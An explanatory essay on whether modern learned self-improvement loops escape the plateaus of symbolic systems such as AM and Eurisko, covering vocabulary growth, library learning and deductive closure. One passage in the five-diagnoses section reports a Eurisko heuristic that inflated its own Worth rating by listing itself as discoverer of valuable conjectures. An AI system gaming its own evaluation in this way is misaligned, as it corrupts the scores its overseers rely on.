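# Whether learned self-improvement loops escape the failures of symbolic self-improving programs

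## The symbolic programs and the learned loops being compared

In a self-improvement loop, a system's outputs are used to change the system, which then produces the next outputs. The idea dates back to at least the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Working programs that did something similar on a far smaller scale appeared about a decade later. They were symbolic, meaning that their builders wrote knowledge as explicit rules and concepts and gave the programs ways to add to them. Symbolic bootstrapping is the attempt to make such a program keep improving its own rules and concepts without limit. The best-known programs that extended themselves in this way, AM, Eurisko, Soar and PRODIGY, each made real progress and then levelled off.

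Interest in self-improving programs returned with large language models, neural networks that learn to predict text. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sampled 1,250 papers on self-improvement from 2024 to 2026 and found that 74% dated from 2026, though their searches favoured recent work. The newer systems keep most of what they know in numerical weights instead of written rules, and many can check an answer by running a program. It is therefore unclear whether they face the obstacles that stopped the older programs.

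### How the symbolic programs worked

*AM* (Lenat, 1976) describes a program of the same name that explored elementary mathematics. The program began with 115 concepts from set theory, such as equality and deletion. Each concept was a record with about 25 slots, including a definition, examples, generalizations and a numerical Worth, and most slots started empty. About 250 heuristics (rules of thumb that propose, guide or judge steps in a search) governed how AM filled a slot and when it made a new concept.

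AM managed all of this work through an agenda, a list of tasks such as "fill in examples of primes". Each task had the reasons heuristics had given for it and a priority computed from those reasons. AM took the task with the highest priority, ran the heuristics stored with the relevant concepts, and returned to the agenda. Running a heuristic could fill a slot, create a concept or add tasks to the agenda. AM had no target theorem or stopping condition, and kept choosing the tasks its heuristics rated most interesting.

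Lenat's trace of how AM arrived at prime numbers illustrates the mechanism. AM had defined the operation "divisors of" and found 26 examples of it. A heuristic that recommends examining extreme cases then led to a task on numbers with very few divisors. AM found no numbers with zero divisors, only 1 with one divisor, and 24 numbers with exactly two. It found no obvious pattern in these 24 and made them a new concept. In the next task, it found that numbers with three divisors all seemed to be squares of numbers with two, and it raised the new concept's interest rating from 100 to 600. The user then named the concept "Primes". AM later conjectured that every number above 1 has a unique factorization into primes, but it could not prove this or any other conjecture.

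AM's performance fell off as it moved away from its starting concepts, because it had too few good heuristics for the fields it had opened up. Lenat and Brown write in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that making heuristics another field for AM to explore seemed a straightforward remedy at the time.

This work led to Eurisko, in which a heuristic is a concept like any other, with slots, a Worth between 0 and 1,000 and a record of past performance, so one heuristic can operate on another. Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983) that each heuristic at first consisted of two large blocks of code, an IF and a THEN, and that edits to these blocks nearly always produced something useless. Lenat then split the blocks into dozens of specialized slots. As the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, edits began to produce heuristics worth keeping.

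One of Eurisko's heuristics was to generalize any operator that had succeeded many times. In one case, Eurisko applied it to H12, another heuristic with such a record, by replacing an AND with an OR in H12's test for possible relevance. The new version passed that test much more often but was useless in every extra case, so Eurisko deleted it. Eurisko then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one that forbade replacing AND with OR in the IF part of any heuristic. It gave each only some chance of taking effect while it tracked their results, and the ban on replacing AND with OR survived.

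Eurisko's best-known success came in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a science-fiction wargame in which players design a fleet on a fixed budget. It designed fleets, simulated battles between them, and turned the differences between winner and loser into new design heuristics. Its fleets won the national tournaments of 1981 and 1982.

Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1980s, learns from its own problem-solving. When its rules do not determine what to do next, Soar creates a subgoal to resolve this impasse. Once the subgoal yields a result, Soar traces back through the rules that fired to find which facts of the original situation the result depended on. It then stores a new rule, called a chunk, that goes from those facts to the result in a single step. *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a chapter of the current Soar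 manual, reports that for some agents one chunk can replace hundreds of rule firings.

A chunk that keeps less detail applies to more new cases. In the manual's example, an agent does column subtraction. An older version of Soar learns a rule for a column with 0 above 7, where the next column holds a 0 and the one after it a 5. The newer version learns a rule for any column whose top digit is smaller than its bottom digit, with a 0 next to it and a digit of at least 1 beyond that. The same agent learns 1,263 rules in the older version and 8 in the newer one.

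PRODIGY, also from Carnegie Mellon and developed a few years later, was a planner. Given a starting state, a set of goals and a list of actions with their preconditions and effects, it searched for a sequence of actions that achieved the goals. At each step it chose which goal to work on and which action to try. Its learning component, built by Steven Minton, took a finished search and constructed a proof of why a particular choice had succeeded or failed. It kept only the conditions that the proof relied on and stored the result as a rule for controlling later searches.

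Suppose blocks A, B and C are all on the table, and PRODIGY's goals are to have A on B and B on C. If it puts A on B first, it must take A off again, because B cannot move with something on top of it. From that explanation, PRODIGY can learn to put B on C first when both goals are unmet. This technique, called explanation-based learning, needs only one example to produce a rule that holds for any blocks in that arrangement.

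### Five diagnoses

Builders and critics gave different accounts of why programs like these levelled off. No program had all five conditions to the same degree.

- Lenat came to blame AM's vocabulary, the primitive concepts and operations in which it could state candidate ideas: short pieces of the programming language Lisp happened to suit elementary mathematics, and AM's edits stopped paying off once definitions had grown from a couple of lines to half a page. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, added that one of AM's most productive heuristics created concepts that it could not itself take as input, so it worked only once.
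- Dietterich (1986), in *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, pointed to deductive closure: if a program's knowledge is everything that follows logically from what it already holds, whatever the cost of deriving it, then some learning programs never change what they know. Dietterich, in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, accordingly separated systems that only become more efficient from systems whose knowledge grows.
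- Jürgen Schmidhuber objected in 1987 that evaluation in Eurisko was ungrounded, since, as Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, recount, its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the outputs and pruned bad heuristics by hand. Lenat had himself reported a heuristic that reached nearly the highest possible Worth by adding its own name to the discoverers of valuable conjectures.
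- Minton found in PRODIGY that learned rules can cost more to consult than they save, which he called the utility problem. Milind Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom traced a similar slowdown in Soar to match cost, the work of finding out which stored pieces of knowledge apply to the present situation.
- Lenat also reported high overhead at the metalevel, the part of a system that reasons about, chooses or changes the system's own reasoning: testing one new heuristic might require Eurisko to build and test a dozen ordinary concepts. He had designed Eurisko so that it could rewrite its own control code as well, and every attempt ended in bugs.

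### The learned loops, one step at a time

Ren and colleagues divide a modern AI agent into a model with weights $\theta$ and a scaffold $\Sigma$ of prompts, memory, tools and control code around the model. The scaffold is more commonly called a harness. A round of self-improvement replaces $\theta_t$ with $\theta_{t+1}$, $\Sigma_t$ with $\Sigma_{t+1}$, or both.

A self-improving system needs an evaluator to score candidates as better or worse. A verifier is an evaluator that checks candidates mechanically, such as a proof checker or a test suite. Chen and colleagues reserve the word for evaluators with soundness guarantees, and use "judge" for learned or prompted evaluators that lack them. A proof checker that works correctly never accepts a false proof, while a test suite can pass a faulty program.

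Pretraining comes first. The model reads a long text and at each position assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). Training adjusts the weights to reduce

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

which is small when the model gave high probability to the token $x_t$ that actually came next. The text itself supplies the score. The product is a base model. Pretraining on human text is not a self-improvement loop, because the model's outputs do not go back into it, but the loops below generally start from a model that has been through it.

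Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards closes the loop. The model samples several answers $y_1, \dots, y_k$ to a problem $x$, and a verifier gives each a reward $r_i$, typically 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. In a common form of the method, training then moves the weights in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} (r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward for that problem. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The correct answers become more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and that problem contributes nothing to the update.

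The problems in that scheme usually come from people. In self-play between a proposer and a solver, the system also writes the problems, and a single model often takes both roles. For example, the proposer might write a short program and an input, and the solver tries to predict the output. Running the program gives the correct answer. The solver earns a reward for being right. The proposer typically earns one only if the solver succeeds on some attempts and fails on others, which pushes it towards problems at the edge of what the solver can do. Training uses both rewards to update weights. In what Chen and colleagues call the zero-data regime, the loop starts with only a base model and no outside training problems.

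Evolutionary program search improves programs without changing the language model's weights. In FunSearch (2023), a Google DeepMind system, people write an evaluator that runs a candidate program and returns a score, such as the size of the mathematical object the program constructs. The system then picks some high-scoring programs from a database, puts them in a prompt, and has a language model write a variation. If the new program runs, it enters the database with its score and may be used in later prompts. AlphaEvolve, its 2025 successor, applies the same method to larger programs. AM also altered short programs, but it used a fixed set of editing operations instead of a language model.

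An agent with a skill library likewise keeps its model fixed and stores procedures as text or code. The usual example is Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the video game Minecraft. It writes a program for a task such as making a tool, runs it in the game, and revises it in response to errors. It also calls the language model again to judge whether the task is complete. If so, Voyager stores the program under a description of what it does. On later tasks, it retrieves the programs whose descriptions fit best and builds on them.

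Some agents can also edit their own harness, the code that controls how they work. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) keeps an archive of coding agents. It selects one, has that agent modify its own code, and tests the result on a set of programming tasks. New versions that still work join the archive, even if they score below their parent, because a weaker version sometimes leads to a stronger one. The system is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003), a theoretical design that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses test results instead of proof.

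The table sets the old programs and the new loops side by side.

| System or loop | What changes | What supplies the score | What persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM | Concepts and their slots | Built-in heuristics for interest and Worth | The enlarged set of concepts |
| Eurisko | Concepts, heuristics and kinds of slot | Worth ratings, simulations and the user | Concepts and heuristics that survive pruning |
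| Soar | The store of rules | No separate score: a result in a subgoal is enough | Chunks |
| PRODIGY | Rules that control search | A proof, then an estimate of time saved against matching cost | Control rules that pay their way |
| Pretraining | Weights | The actual next token in the text | Weights |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Weights | A verifier | Weights |
| Proposer–solver self-play | Weights, and the problems posed | A verifier for the solver, the solver's success rate for the proposer | Weights, and in some designs the problems |
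| Evolutionary program search | Candidate programs | An evaluator that runs each program | The database of programs |
| Skill library | Stored procedures | The environment, tests or a judge | The library |
| Harness self-editing | Prompts, tools, memory and control code | Usually results on a set of test tasks | The edited harness, or an archive of versions |

These loops can be combined. For instance, an agent may keep a skill library while running on a model trained with reinforcement learning. A model that only revises a draft within one conversation is a different case, because nothing carries over to the next task unless the result is stored.

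### Removed or relocated

For each of the five conditions, a learned loop has removed the condition if no part of the loop meets it, and has relocated the condition if another part now does.

A café has a queue at the till because one person takes every order. The owner lets customers order by phone, and the queue disappears. But if the only espresso machine can't make drinks as fast as customers order them, they now wait at the other end of the counter. Someone who watches only the till can't tell whether the owner has removed the wait or only moved it.

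For this reason, the loop has to include everything it needs for another round: the model, the harness, the source of problems, the evaluator, and any people who write or repair these. Otherwise the test would be too easy to pass, since a designer can always remove a condition from the model by giving the work to a person. The test would be too easy to fail if any use of resources counted as a relocation. Every loop uses computing time, but this counts as match cost only when the time is spent finding out which stored knowledge applies.

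Relocating a condition can also help. If a café's bottleneck moves from the till to the espresso machine, the machine may be quicker than the till was, and a second machine may cost less than a second cashier. When a loop has relocated a condition, it therefore matters how much the condition limits the loop in its new place, and whether more computing power or human work would reduce that limit.

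## Fixed vocabulary: whether learned systems create new concepts

AM stored its definitions in Lisp, which can express any computation, so in principle it could have stated any mathematical concept that has a computable definition. But a program that generates candidates through small edits and combinations often finds short definitions and almost never finds long ones. The program's primitives largely determine which concepts have short definitions, and so which ones it has a realistic chance of finding.

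A program can extend its vocabulary by adding primitives. Once it has a term for prime numbers, many statements about primes become short enough to find. A loop escapes a fixed vocabulary if it keeps adding terms that make its next discoveries short enough to find.

### Why small edits worked on mathematics

Each concept in AM had a definition in the form of a short Lisp test that returned true or false. The definition of a set of sets, slightly simplified from the version that Lenat prints, was

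`(AND (Set s) (EVERY s Set))`

This means that *s* is a set and every member of *s* is a set. To generalize the concept, AM could put List wherever Set appeared:

`(AND (List s) (EVERY s List))`

The new test picks out lists of lists, and the edit that produced it required no understanding of sets or lists. AM simply treated this test as defining a concept similar to the old one but more general. It gave the concept its own record and could later look for examples of it and conjectures about it.

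AM's other edits, such as composing two functions, dropping an argument or removing a recursion, were equally mechanical ways to transform a Lisp program. Lenat and Brown concluded that these edits worked because of Lisp itself. John McCarthy had designed Lisp on mathematical foundations, so common mathematical functions have very short Lisp definitions, and a small change to one definition often yields another. On this account, AM was exploring short Lisp programs, a high proportion of which happened to be meaningful to mathematicians, and Lenat wrote that its success then looked "much more like a fluke".

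The same edits worked poorly on heuristics. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat had proposed that a heuristic similar to a useful one would be useful in similar situations. That may be true of heuristics with similar meanings, but AM's edits produced heuristics with similar text. Many of the IF and THEN blocks ran to more than a page of Lisp, and changing one word in a page of code rarely produces a heuristic with a similar meaning. Eurisko's failed edit to H12 changed only one word, replacing AND with OR.

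Eurisko had the same difficulty when it edited ordinary programs. Lisp has two tests for equality. EQ checks whether two names refer to the same object in memory, and EQUAL checks whether two objects have the same contents. After Eurisko found that EQ is the stricter test, it swapped one for the other in its own code. Lenat reports occasional improvements, but most swaps from EQ to EQUAL were useless and most swaps in the other direction introduced bugs. Eurisko succeeded at programming only with functions that its builders had already broken into small labelled pieces.

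This explanation fits the record well, though Lenat never tested it in isolation. He acknowledged that applying it to AM and Eurisko was circular, because he had drawn his criteria from those same programs. The representation of heuristics also changed gradually over six years, along with much else in Eurisko. A cleaner test would have been to give one program the same task in two representations and count the useful edits in each.

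### Eurisko's slots and Haase's closure requirement

Lenat considered several remedies for AM's decline, including new editing operations, new heuristics and a human partner. The remedy that worked best in Eurisko was splitting the heuristics' IF and THEN blocks into specialized slots, which made definitions short again. To choose the slots, Eurisko's builders read through the blocks for code that many heuristics had in common. For example, many heuristics printed something near the end of their run, so the builders created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint, moved the printing instructions into it, and left out the details that every heuristic shared. They repeated this for other kinds of test and action until no general IF or THEN block remained.

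Eurisko could also add slots itself. When it designed three-dimensional computer chips, its Parts slot came to hold dozens and sometimes hundreds of entries per device. One heuristic was to split any slot with at least three times as many entries as the average slot. Another gave possible ways to split it, such as by the format of the entries. Eurisko replaced Parts with separate slots for gates, doped regions (areas of silicon with added impurities), wires and so on, so existing heuristics could treat each kind of part differently. On average, it defined one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found.

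Eurisko's vocabulary was therefore not simply fixed, but the slot language did not lead to good results in every domain. In elementary mathematics, Eurisko ran for about 500 hours and produced 200 concepts that both it and human readers judged interesting, including 11 heuristics and 7 kinds of slot. Lenat was disappointed that none of the heuristics was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. He suspected that the field was too well explored, or that he had organized Eurisko's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

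Eurisko could split an overfull slot, but people made another change to its vocabulary during the chip work. The program began with terms for regions of material and electric fields, and soon rediscovered standard components such as the MOSFET transistor, which were short expressions in those terms. The project's expert, the Stanford engineer James Gibbons, then decided that this level of description was too low, and the team moved Eurisko to a language of conduction paths.

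Kenneth Haase built a program called Cyrano to reimplement Eurisko and find out what such systems need. In an early account of Cyrano, Haase called Lenat and Brown's explanation correct but incomplete. The first definition of multiplication was one edit away from AM's starting point and "divisors of" was five edits away, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both. Haase thought AM's more important achievement was defining numbers and primes as concepts, because it could then build on them.

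Haase made this a requirement called closure (unrelated to deductive closure): a program must be able to use the concepts it forms as inputs to the process that formed them. If a program has 10 concepts and one way of combining two of them, it can form at most 100 combinations, counting order, and then nothing new. If it can feed the results back in, it has up to 110 concepts to combine in the next round, and 12,100 possible combinations. Feeding results back makes further discovery possible but also makes the search grow explosively.

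Several of AM's heuristics met the requirement. One restricted an operation to an interesting subset of its inputs. AM used it to restrict addition to primes, found that the sums seemed to cover the even numbers, and arrived at Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The restricted operation was itself an operation, so AM could have applied the same heuristic to it again.

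The heuristic CANONIZE took AM from sets to numbers, but it did not meet that standard. AM had one test for whether two lists were equal and another for whether they were the same size. CANONIZE looked for a way to rewrite lists so that any two of the same size would become equal, and found that it could replace every element with the symbol T. A list of three apples and a list of three chairs both became (T T T). The user named these lists of Ts "Numbers".

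AM never represented the idea that lists fall into groups by size. It had only the lists of Ts, and CANONIZE could recognize just a few groupings that came from simple changes to a list, such as reordering or deleting elements. Because the Ts were identical, there were no more groupings of that kind to find. Haase's version for Cyrano produces groups, such as the class of all lists with five elements, and carries operations over to them, so that joining two lists becomes adding two numbers. He expected that a program could then group the groups and reach concepts such as modular arithmetic. Cyrano had not done this when he wrote, and he had little to report on how a program should choose among the many possible groupings.

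### When a new term pays for itself

That choice matters because every new term has a cost. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, state two conditions that a useful new primitive must satisfy. Let $F$ be a family of tasks, $\mathcal{L}$ the current language, and $\mathcal{L}'$ the same language with a new primitive $\pi$. Let $L^B_{\mathcal{L}}(f)$ be the length of the shortest solution to task $f$ that the system can find within a search budget $B$, with the length counted as infinite if it finds none. The first condition is amortized compression:

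$$L_{\mathcal{L}}(\pi) + \sum_{f \in F} L^B_{\mathcal{L}'}(f) < \sum_{f \in F} L^B_{\mathcal{L}}(f).$$

The primitive's definition must be shorter than the total length it saves across the family. The second condition, feasibility extension, is that at least some tasks go from unsolvable to solvable within the budget.

For example, suppose a system has 10 primitives, and the solution to a task is a sequence of six of them. There are $10^6$ possible sequences of that length. If the system adds an abstraction that stands for four consecutive primitives in the solution, the solution has only three items. The library now has 11 entries, so there are $11^3 = 1{,}331$ possible sequences of three items. A system that can test only 10,000 sequences would probably have missed the solution before, but it can now test every sequence of three items.

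Choosing one item from 10 takes about 3.3 bits, so the original solution takes about 19.9 bits. With the abstraction added as an eleventh item, the solution needs only three choices and takes about 10.4 bits, which is about 9.6 fewer. Defining the abstraction uses four of the old primitives and takes about 13.3 bits, so adding it reduces the total length only when at least two similar tasks use it.

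Suppose the system also adds 89 useless abstractions. The library then has 100 entries, so the three-item solution is among $100^3 = 10^6$ candidates. The good abstraction still keeps the solution short, but the search is as large as it was at the start.

| Library | Entries | Length of solution | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original primitives | 10 | 6 | 1,000,000 |
| With one good abstraction | 11 | 3 | 1,331 |
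| With the good abstraction and 89 useless ones | 100 | 3 | 1,000,000 |
| With an abstraction that saves one step and 5 useless ones | 16 | 5 | 1,048,576 |

In general, if $b$ primitives grow to $b+m$ and the solution shrinks from length $L$ to length $L'$, the search becomes smaller only when

$$b + m < b^{L/L'}.$$

If an abstraction halves the length of a solution, the vocabulary can also contain many unneeded entries without cancelling the benefit, but it can contain very few if the abstraction saves only one step out of six, as the last row shows. Haase argued in 1986 that a discovery program's search gets worse as its vocabulary grows, and that the program must eventually modify its own search methods to compensate.

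The example assumes that the system tries all entries equally often. If a learned guide predicts which entries suit the task, clutter matters less. Suppose the guide gives each of the three correct entries a probability of 1 in 20, even though the library holds 100. The system then needs about $20^3 = 8{,}000$ attempts on average instead of a million. The number of attempts now depends on the guide's accuracy rather than the library's size.

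Taken literally, Cao and Yang's first condition is too permissive. Unsolved tasks count as infinitely long, so if one task in the family starts out unsolvable, the right-hand side is infinite. The inequality then holds for any primitive that makes the whole family solvable, even one that merely stores the answer to a single hard task. They clearly want to exclude such primitives, since they require a benefit across a family of problems. One repair is to measure compression only on tasks that the system can solve both before and after the addition.

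### Programs that build their own libraries

In 2021, Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented DreamCoder, a system designed to add abstractions of this sort. It starts with a small programming language and a set of tasks, each given as examples of what a program should do, and repeats three steps. First it searches for programs that solve the tasks. Then it looks for fragments that recur across its solutions, rewriting the programs where necessary to expose what they have in common, and adds a fragment to the library if this reduces the combined length of the library and the solutions. Finally it trains a neural network to predict which library functions a task will need, using its past solutions and new problems it makes by running random programs built from the library.

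These abstractions meet Haase's closure requirement, because a new function can call older ones and later functions can call it. On tasks with lists of numbers, DreamCoder learned a function that finds the largest element, used it to build one that finds the *n*th largest, and used that to sort a list. The sorting program is short in the enlarged library, but in the original primitives it is so long that the team estimates brute-force search would take far longer than the age of the universe to find it. The abstractions therefore satisfy feasibility extension as well as compression.

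DreamCoder also worked on 60 formulas from physics and mathematics, starting from arithmetic and general functions for processing lists. It first built vector operations, such as the inner product, and then used them in a general template for inverse-square laws. It eventually solved 93% of the formulas. Its solutions stayed short, while AM's definitions had grown longer as it progressed, because DreamCoder kept moving shared code into its library, much as Eurisko's builders had moved printing instructions into a slot.

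DreamCoder's method for finding shared fragments was slow. Stitch, which Matthew Bowers and colleagues published in 2023, takes a collection of programs and searches directly for the abstraction that would compress them most, discarding whole groups of candidates that cannot beat the best one so far. It ran thousands of times faster than DreamCoder's method and used far less memory. Stitch does not solve tasks itself, so it needs another system to supply the programs.

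In LILO, a successor from 2024, Gabriel Grand and colleagues used a language model for that job. The model writes candidate solutions, Stitch extracts abstractions from the successful ones, and the model gives each abstraction a readable name and description. Stitch's abstractions are anonymous functions, and the language model used them more effectively once they had names and descriptions. A new term can therefore compress a set of programs well and still be of little use to a system that has no information about its purpose.

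Cao and Yang accept that DreamCoder and Stitch create new primitives, but describe this ability as bounded. Both systems work in formal programming languages, on tasks and with evaluators that people supply. Within those limits, the old diagnosis of a fixed vocabulary no longer holds, because the systems add primitives, reuse them, and solve some problems they could not solve otherwise. DreamCoder's physics library still contains what was useful for 60 formulas that people had chosen. Nothing in the method would lead DreamCoder to concepts that were not useful for its tasks.

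### Features that nobody specified

Cao and Yang claim more broadly that current models inherit their concepts from their training data and do not introduce new ones on their own initiative. They imagine a model with no training in mathematics and no concept of number being shown scenes with five apples, seven chairs and three people. They ask whether it could form the concept "number" by itself and keep it for later use, and answer that no current system does this. Their argument is conceptual, and they offer no experiment on this case.

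One reply is that neural networks form concepts differently. Eurisko's programmers had to define a slot before Eurisko could split one. In a neural network, gradient descent adjusts numerical weights to reduce an error, and the network comes to represent whatever properties of the input help reduce it. Researchers call these properties features. The designer chooses the architecture and the training signal but does not list the features.

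A small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023 shows how far a feature can be from anything in the input. They trained it to add numbers modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours: after 112 comes 0. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about order or size. When the researchers examined the trained weights, they found that the network represented the numbers as angles around circles. It combined them using relations such as

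$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b,$$

so that adding two numbers became adding two rotations. Trigonometry is very old, but nobody had given it to this network.

One experiment partly parallels the example of the apples and chairs. In 2019 Khaled Nasr and colleagues showed patterns of dots to a network that had learned to classify photographs of objects. Some of its units responded most strongly to a particular number of dots, largely regardless of how the dots looked, even though nobody had trained the network to count. But in 2021 Gwangsu Kim and colleagues found similar units in a network with random, untrained weights, so some sensitivity to quantity may come with the architecture. A unit that responds most to about seven dots also falls well short of a concept of number that the network can use for adding or comparing. These experiments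 make Cao and Yang's "no" seem too strong for the first step, forming something that tracks number, but they do not refute it for the later steps of keeping the concept and reusing it elsewhere.

AlphaZero is a better test of whether the concepts must come from people. Google DeepMind's program learned chess only from the rules and games against itself, and became far stronger than any human player. Thomas McGrath and colleagues showed that familiar ideas, such as king safety, could be read from its network's activations. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, first released in 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues then looked for ideas that human players do not have.

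They treated a concept as a direction in the space of the network's activations. To find candidates, they compared the activations along a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with those along a worse line, and looked for a direction that consistently separated the two. Most directions mean nothing, so they applied two filters. The first kept concepts that could be taught. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that strongly involved the concept and checked whether it then chose better moves in other such positions. The second kept concepts that were novel, meaning that the direction was easier to reconstruct from the activations in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games.

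They then tested the surviving concepts on four leading grandmasters. Each player solved a set of positions, studied other positions from the same concepts with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and then solved a further set. All four did better on the final set than on the first. Four players are too few to measure the size of the effect, and some of the gain could have come from practice with unusual positions. Many of the examples also combined familiar ideas, such as space and piece activity, in ways that go against usual human priorities. Even so, the study is good evidence that a learned system can develop something useful that people did not put there, and that people can extract and learn from it.

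This loop also meets Haase's requirement, though less visibly. Each layer of the network takes the features of the layer below as input. The network also guides the search that produces AlphaZero's next round of training games, so new features affect the data from which later ones develop. But the board representation, the set of legal moves and the definition of winning never change. Although AlphaZero has removed the fixed vocabulary of concepts within chess, it cannot detect when its board representation is a poor description of some other problem.

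### Terms that language models inherit and define

A language model starts with many more words and functions that people have already defined than AM did. These matter more than its list of tokens, which is fixed but can spell any word or program, and so matters about as little as Lisp's fixed character set. Pretraining makes the existing words and functions likely in the right contexts, which is equivalent to making them short, because an item to which the model gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to specify. A language model may need very few bits to specify a common mathematical term where AM would have needed half a page of Lisp.

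This inheritance also addresses Lenat and Brown's original problem. A language model is trained on a great deal of code and human changes to code, so its edits tend to fit the program's purpose, unlike random word swaps. In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Joel Lehman and colleagues put between one and five bugs into a short program and measured how often a single edit repaired it. As the number of bugs rose, conventional random edits soon almost never worked, while edits from a language model continued to work much more often.

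Lenat had to design a representation in which random edits would be meaningful. A language model doesn't need a specially designed representation because it has learned what meaningful edits look like. For ordinary programming, this seems to remove the obstacle that held Lenat up for six years. But the model depends on what people have already written instead of on a well-designed language, so it has less to go on in fields with little written material. Nobody has measured precisely how fast its edits become less useful as the subject moves away from the training data.

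A model can also define new terms. It can write "call a number *balanced* if it has as many odd divisors as even ones" and then reason about balanced numbers, or it can write a function and call it. The definition lasts only as long as the conversation unless the harness stores it or further training builds it into the weights. Reinforcement learning can have a related effect without naming anything, by making a useful sequence of steps more probable so that the model reaches it with less computation. Defining terms is therefore only part of what Cao and Yang want, which is for the system to detect that its current terms are inadequate, introduce a better one and keep it.

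Cao and Yang argue that language models fall short, citing studies in which the models' research ideas were narrow and mostly recombined existing ones. The narrowness is a real limitation, but the recombination is weaker evidence, because by Cao and Yang's own definition a new primitive can be a combination of old ones. DreamCoder built "largest element" entirely from functions it already had, and AM likewise built its concept of prime numbers by combining divisors with the number two. A combination counts as a new concept if naming it makes a family of other problems easier, and readers can't tell whether it does from a list of proposed ideas.

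*Self-Revising Discovery Systems*, a paper from MIT, describes discovery in a similar way, using category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures and the mappings between them. In its framework, the evidence, operations and verifiers of a research project all have types, and a discovery is a justified revision of that whole arrangement. This definition would also cover cases that DreamCoder's method leaves out, where a new concept changes which results count as evidence. Cao and Yang give the example of entropy, whose usefulness became clear through theories and technologies that could not have existed without it.

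The thought experiment about number is hard to run on a language model because human text is full of numbers. A fair version would remove a concept and its close relatives from the pretraining data, then test whether the model introduces the concept when it would help with a range of tasks. The test would have to run long enough to show whether the model reuses the concept on tasks for which nobody had suggested it. DreamCoder passes a small version of this test by learning a function for the largest element, which its starting library lacks, and AlphaZero passes another in chess. For language models in open-ended work, generating candidate terms is now easier than selecting the useful ones. A model can propose 90 abstractions in a few minutes, but if only one is good, the loop needs a way to discard the other 89.

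## Deductive closure: whether a loop without new data can gain knowledge

DreamCoder built its sorting program entirely from functions it already had. With unlimited time, it could have found an equivalent program using only its original primitives, so in a sense it could sort lists before it learned anything. Dietterich applied this reasoning to learning programs in general and concluded that several well-known ones acquired no knowledge.

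### Knowledge with unlimited computing time

The argument starts from Allen Newell's knowledge level, which describes a program by its goals and what it knows, without reference to how its code works. To determine what a program knows, Dietterich imagines giving it unlimited time and memory before each action and watching what it does. The program doesn't know a fact if no amount of computing would lead it to act on that fact. It has gained knowledge only if its behavior with unlimited time and memory has changed.

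LEX, an early 1980s program that learned to solve integrals, does not meet this standard. It started with the usual rules of integration and a search that would eventually solve any integral those rules can solve. After each success, it identified where each rule had helped and stored heuristics to guide later searches. The heuristics made LEX faster, but with unlimited time it would have solved the same integrals without them. Dietterich calls this symbol-level learning, which improves a program's performance without changing its knowledge.

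Explanation-based learning has the same result. One such program learned to judge whether it is safe to stack one object on another. It could already prove the answer for any pair of objects from its built-in theory. A training example added nothing to that theory and only prompted the program to turn one of those proofs into a quick rule comparing volume times density. Dietterich puts Soar's chunking in the same class, as a way of caching results in a general form.

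Other programs do gain knowledge. Suppose a database holds the rule that all men are mortal. It can't answer whether Homer is mortal until someone enters the fact that Homer is a man, and no amount of computation could have produced the answer before then. ID3, which learns to classify objects from examples, draws conclusions that its inputs don't imply. Given one pretty object, a small red square, it classifies everything as pretty. After it is also given an ugly object, a large black square, it classifies red objects as pretty and black ones as ugly, although size would have separated the two examples just as well. Dietterich calls such a step an inductive leap, and unlike a deduction from true premises, it can be wrong.

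Deductive closure appears to limit what a self-improving program can learn. If the program learns only by deduction and takes in nothing from outside, everything it will ever know is implicit in its starting rules, and it has, in Dietterich's words, "no source of novelty". More rounds may make it much faster, but they can't add to the problems it could solve given enough time. Soar's chunking and PRODIGY's explanations both worked by deduction, so the argument gave a principled reason to expect them to level off. But neither program came near this limit, because the time spent consulting what it had learned slowed it down long before it ran out of consequences to derive.

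### The grandmaster problem

The main difficulty with the definition, as Dietterich saw, is that it implies a grandmaster gains no knowledge from years of study. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so anyone who has learned them already counts as knowing how to play perfectly. Dietterich found this unsatisfying and suggested treating the grandmaster as two systems. One knows the rules and could in principle search every possible game. The other is a growing memory of good and bad positions, which does gain knowledge because it takes in results from the search.

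Under this repair, whether a system gains knowledge depends on where one draws its boundary. LEX as a whole gains none, even though its heuristics gain knowledge from its problem solver. Dietterich accepts that drawing the boundary around the entire universe would probably make all learning symbol-level, and that drawing it around a simple memory unit would make any stored input count as knowledge.

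Another option is to change the definition. *Machine Learning*, Dietterich's later review of the field, describes Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern's proposal to separate implicit beliefs from explicit ones. A belief might be explicit if a program has stored it or can compute it within a fixed time. The program then learns whenever it brings another belief within that limit, so LEX's speed-ups count as learning. But this definition does not distinguish between working out a consequence and acquiring a fact. Much of the disagreement about closed loops comes from taking conclusions reached under one definition and applying them to the other.

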